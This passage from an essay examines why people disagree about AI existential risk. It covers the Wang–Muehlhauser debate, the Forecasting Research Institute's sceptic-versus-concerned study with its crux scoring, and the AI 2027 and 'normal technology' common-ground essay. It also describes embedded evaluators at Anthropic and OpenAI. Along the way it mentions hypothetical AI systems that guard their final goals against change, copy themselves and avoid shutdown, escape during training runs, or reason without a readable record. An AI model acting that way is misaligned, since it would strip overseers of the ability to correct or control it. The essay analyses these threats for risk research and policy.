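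Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient, while Muehlhauser defined it as the ability to use resources efficiently to achieve goals. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, is extremely intelligent by Muehlhauser's definition but not intelligent at all by Wang's. Wang therefore thought that Muehlhauser's warnings concerned machines nobody would ever build. Muehlhauser replied that his definition covered Wang's systems too, and asked whether humans were close to a natural limit on the ability to achieve goals. Wang did not answer that question, but the danger depends on it much more than on how intelligence is defined.

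They also disagreed about whether an AI system's goals stay fixed. Wang expected them to change with experience, and thought the original ones might eventually no longer dominate. Muehlhauser distinguished final goals from the intermediate goals that serve them. He agreed that intermediate goals would change, but thought an advanced system would protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to finish a video game within 30 minutes, he would confidently predict that it would succeed, even though he wouldn't know how it would do so.

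The dispute over whether safety comes from design or education was smaller than it appeared. Muehlhauser preferred to design a system that would learn what people value, so his approach also depended on learning. Wang's remaining objection was that people agree on almost nothing, so he wondered who would decide what the system should value.

Wang and Muehlhauser both accepted that nobody knew enough about AI safety to be sure of anything. Wang concluded that nobody had the evidence to ask other researchers to slow down, while Muehlhauser concluded that safety research should advance faster than research on making AI more capable. They reached opposite conclusions because they placed the burden of proof on different people.

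Wang ended the exchange after two weeks, saying that trying to convince each other would not be an efficient use of their time. Kahneman's protocol requires each side to name an observation that would change his mind, and neither man had done so. They could have agreed to train a system towards one goal, reward it for others over several months, and check whether it kept the original goal or resisted the change. If a weak system's goal changed, that would support Wang only in part, because Muehlhauser's prediction was about advanced systems.

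### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, discussed threats to humanity for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. Some readers suspected that the participants had not engaged with each other's arguments.

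The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which produced the forecasts compared earlier with the nuclear safety goal. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The institute expected the other eleven, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

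For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, made forecasts and argued online. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
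|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of those cited how governments and the public had responded to AI after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

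- **The groups had not understood each other.** This is unlikely to be the main reason, because each could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did.
- **They expected different things by 2030.** No near-term question they examined explained more than a small part of the gap.
- **They expected different things in the long run.** This explains much more. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans at most economically valuable thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome from AI at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.
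- **They had different worldviews.** The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

When the two groups summarised each other's arguments, the concerned group accurately repeated the sceptics' point that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. But the sceptics left out the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed the omission. The two groups started from opposite default outcomes, so each thought the other's forecast needed the longer chain of events.

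The study is better evidence about these 22 people than about what argument can achieve in general. The institute selected them because they disagreed, and the sceptics had already taken part in the 2022 tournament without being persuaded. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study and also funds AI safety work, recommended many of the concerned participants.

### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, most of them questions whose answers would be known by 2030. To compare them, the organisers needed to measure how much learning the answer to each one would change someone's forecast.

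Suppose Maria thinks an AI catastrophe has a probability of 10%. She considers a possible discovery that has a 30% chance of happening. If it happens, she will raise her forecast to 24%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 4%. The forecasts are consistent, because 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%. Her expected shift is

0.3 × (24 − 10) + 0.7 × (10 − 4) = 4.2 + 4.2 = 8.4 percentage points

The expected upward and downward shifts in a person's risk estimate are always equal, since someone who expected to become more worried on average should already be more worried. This limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. For example, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above.

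Percentage points make sceptics' cruxes look unimportant, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for less than a change from 15% to 18%. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic measure, the "value of information". It can be calculated from the uncertainty in a forecast p:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Uncertainty is zero when p is 0% or 100% and greatest at 50%. The value of a crux is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty once the answer is known. With logarithms to base 10, Maria's uncertainty is 0.141 now. It would be 0.239 if the discovery happened and 0.073 if it didn't, an average of 0.123. The crux is worth 0.018, or about 13% of what she would gain from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

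The table compares Maria's crux with two that Rosenberg and colleagues constructed to match the typical participant's most informative question.

| | Maria | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 10% | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux comes true | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 24% | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 4% | 29.7% | 0.41% |
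| Expected shift | 8.4 points | 7.5 points | 0.9 points |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 13% | 5% | 9% |

The concerned participant's crux looks eight times as important as the sceptic's when measured in percentage points, but the sceptic's is nearly twice as informative when measured as a share of uncertainty.

A crux can inform two people without reducing their disagreement, so the study also measured the "value of discrimination", the amount by which an answer would bring their views closer. The best question by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Even if METR found such a system, the median sceptic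 would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe only to 1%.

Each group would also change its views a lot in response to its own peers. Sceptics would become more worried if superforecasters as a group did, and the concerned group would become much less worried if respected alignment researchers did. This may be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would infer that their peers had seen surprising evidence.

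Some popular subjects of debate barely mattered. Neither median forecast depended on whether American economic growth would exceed 4% a year or whether the government would require tests before deployment. The median concerned participant put the risk at 9% if a six-month pause happened and about 22% if it did not. A world that managed to agree on a pause would probably be more careful in other ways too, so the gap doesn't mean they thought the pause itself would more than halve the risk.

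Good short-term forecasts would be some reason to trust a group, but not a strong reason to trust its forecasts of events decades away. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, but that is little evidence of whether capable systems will kill people.

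Newer studies do not resolve the disagreement either. MIT Sloan describes one in which experts assessed 24 areas of AI risk for the period from 2025 to 2030, first assuming that organisations continue as they are, and then assuming that they take cost-effective precautions. Such assessments can help governments set priorities, but the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed mainly about what would happen after 2030.

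### Common ground in 2025

Two rival camps in the debate over AI's future also had trouble finding their cruxes. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and rapidly surpasses humans. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI is a normal technology. In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where they searched for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

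Carlini then drafted a joint essay, and all six revised it until it represented their views. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* appeared that November. Its eleven points of agreement include several about the technology:

- AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper.
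- If strong AGI arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all.
- AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks but may still fail at simple jobs, such as booking a flight.
- Nobody has solved alignment, and tests often fail to detect misaligned behaviour.

They agreed on policy too. Developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it control of critical systems. Independent auditors should evaluate systems during training and at the end. Governments need their own technical experts and should watch for companies rapidly improving AI in secret.

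| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon |
| How would it arise? | Quickly, once AI automates AI research | Gradually, through experience in the real world that limits the pace |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence of how close or far the automation of AI research is | Little about whether AI can replace people in real jobs |
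| Can other controls make up for poor alignment? | Yes for weaker systems, but probably not for increasingly superhuman ones | They will help to manage AI's effects |

The most important agreement for research is that auditors should examine models during training. Narayanan and Kapoor can support this without believing that superintelligence is near, because auditing costs fairly little and would be useful either way. But the essay sets no limit on risk and doesn't specify what should happen if an auditor finds a dangerous model.

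Opponents can also be wrong when they agree. All six expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem already casts doubt on that prediction.

### Critics inside the laboratories

People who write joint essays can use only what companies make public. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, so they can see how it trains and tests its models. Dario Amodei pledged in September 2026 to bring them into Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that both men left open who would pay the evaluators, what they would see and who they would report to.

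Anthropic first chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not appear to meet that standard. Even an honest evaluator may hesitate to publish a finding that might make its parent company lose a valuable partner.

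In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

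METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can also publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

These terms followed a dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The companies fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, which is a reasonable concern when the same few groups assess several laboratories. But evaluators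 may need the same information to judge a model's risk. They may need to understand a model's architecture, for example, to tell whether it can reason without leaving a readable record.

OpenAI did not sign agreements with its four outside evaluators until November. In October, it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and CNBC's report does not establish who is right. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may learn less from OpenAI's staff, even if they have full access to its computers.

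Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Those regulators can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can criticise Anthropic publicly but cannot stop a training run, and no law requires Anthropic to continue the arrangement. Anthropic also chose its own critic. METR's record of finding weaknesses makes it a credible choice, but a company under less scrutiny could pick a gentler critic.

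Evaluators also must rely on immature methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves in other settings. Access to training records and staff can help by letting evaluators investigate why a model behaved as it did in a test.

Kahneman's protocol suggests two improvements. Before a training run, the company and the evaluator could each record which results would change their minds about its safety. A neutral arbiter could also hold the test data, so the company could not withhold an unwelcome result.

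### Agreement on facts, disagreement on proof

Even a perfect collaboration might not settle what a laboratory should do. Suppose a company and its evaluator agree that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping during a planned run. The company may say nobody has shown the run to be too dangerous, while the evaluator says the company hasn't shown it to be safe enough. More tests would not resolve the dispute, because both sides already agree about the risk.

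A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the burden of proof falls on the concerned group because it predicts a break with the past. That is reasonable in an argument about what will happen. If a virologist predicts that a new virus will cause a pandemic, other scientists can fairly ask for evidence. But the laboratory that wants to grow the virus may still have to show that its containment works, even if most scientists think a pandemic is unlikely.

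People can also disagree about the risk and agree about the response. Several sceptics in the 2023 study considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One participant thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

People planning an adversarial collaboration on AI research should ask each side which results would change its beliefs and which would change its decision. A sceptic might agree to halt a run if the model escaped in more than 1% of trials, and a worried colleague might agree to continue if there was convincing evidence that the rate was below 0.01%. If the result fell between those figures, they would need a rule, or a regulator, to decide who had to prove what.
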